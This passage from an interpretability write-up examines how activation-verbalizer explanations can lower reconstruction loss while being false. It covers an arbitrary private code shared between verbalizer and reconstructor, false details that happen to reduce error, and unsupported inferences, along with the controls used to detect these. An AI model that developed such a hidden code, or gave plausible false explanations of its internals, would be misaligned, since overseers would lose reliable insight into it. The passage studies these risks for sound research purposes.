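The reconstruction loss can be low even when the explanations are false, as long as the verbalizer and reconstructor use words in the same way. Suppose match reports have the activation (1, 0) and tax forms (0, 1). The verbalizer could describe the reports as "a text about gardening" and the forms as "a text about cooking". If the reconstructor learned to turn "gardening" into (1, 0) and "cooking" into (0, 1), the error would be zero and every explanation would be false, which is the problem of arbitrary names applied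 to whole sentences.

In early experiments without the supervised start, some verbalizers did write garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. In the final version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

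Even when the words in an explanation have their ordinary meanings, a false detail can improve the reconstruction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for Korean history, and a passage on that subject has the activation (1, 0). If the explanation leaves out the subject, the reconstructor returns (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the explanation names a Korean king who isn't in the passage, the reconstructor might return (0.9, 0.3), with a squared error of 0.10. The false claim helps because the reconstructor has learned to associate the king with Korean history. An explanation that stated the subject might do even better, but training doesn't guarantee that the verbalizer will produce one.

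The experiments fit this account. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction most on average, followed by deleting a false but related claim, then an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning while the variance explained roughly doubled, so a better reconstruction doesn't imply more accurate details.

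The verbalizer can also add things that are true but not in the vector, because it is a full language model and can draw conclusions from what it finds there. If an activation shows only that a text is about a hospital, the verbalizer may mention doctors because hospitals have doctors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, and note that linear probes and sparse autoencoders are less able to add such inferences because they do only simple calculations on the vector. The supervised start adds to the concern, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first explanations by reading the text and guessing what a language model would need.

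A control like random labels for probes would help measure this. One could give the verbalizer the vector of a different text on the same subject and count how many of its claims still fit the original text. Those claims show only that the vector identifies the subject. The Taboo task already includes a simple version of this control, because an oracle without the activations would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right only 5 percent of the time.

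For text embeddings, one can check the reconstruction more strictly by embedding the description with the original encoder, as Tennenholtz and colleagues did for ELM, instead of training a reconstructor. Because the encoder stays frozen, it can't learn a private code together with the verbalizer. The check still can't detect errors that the encoder is insensitive to, such as a missing "not".
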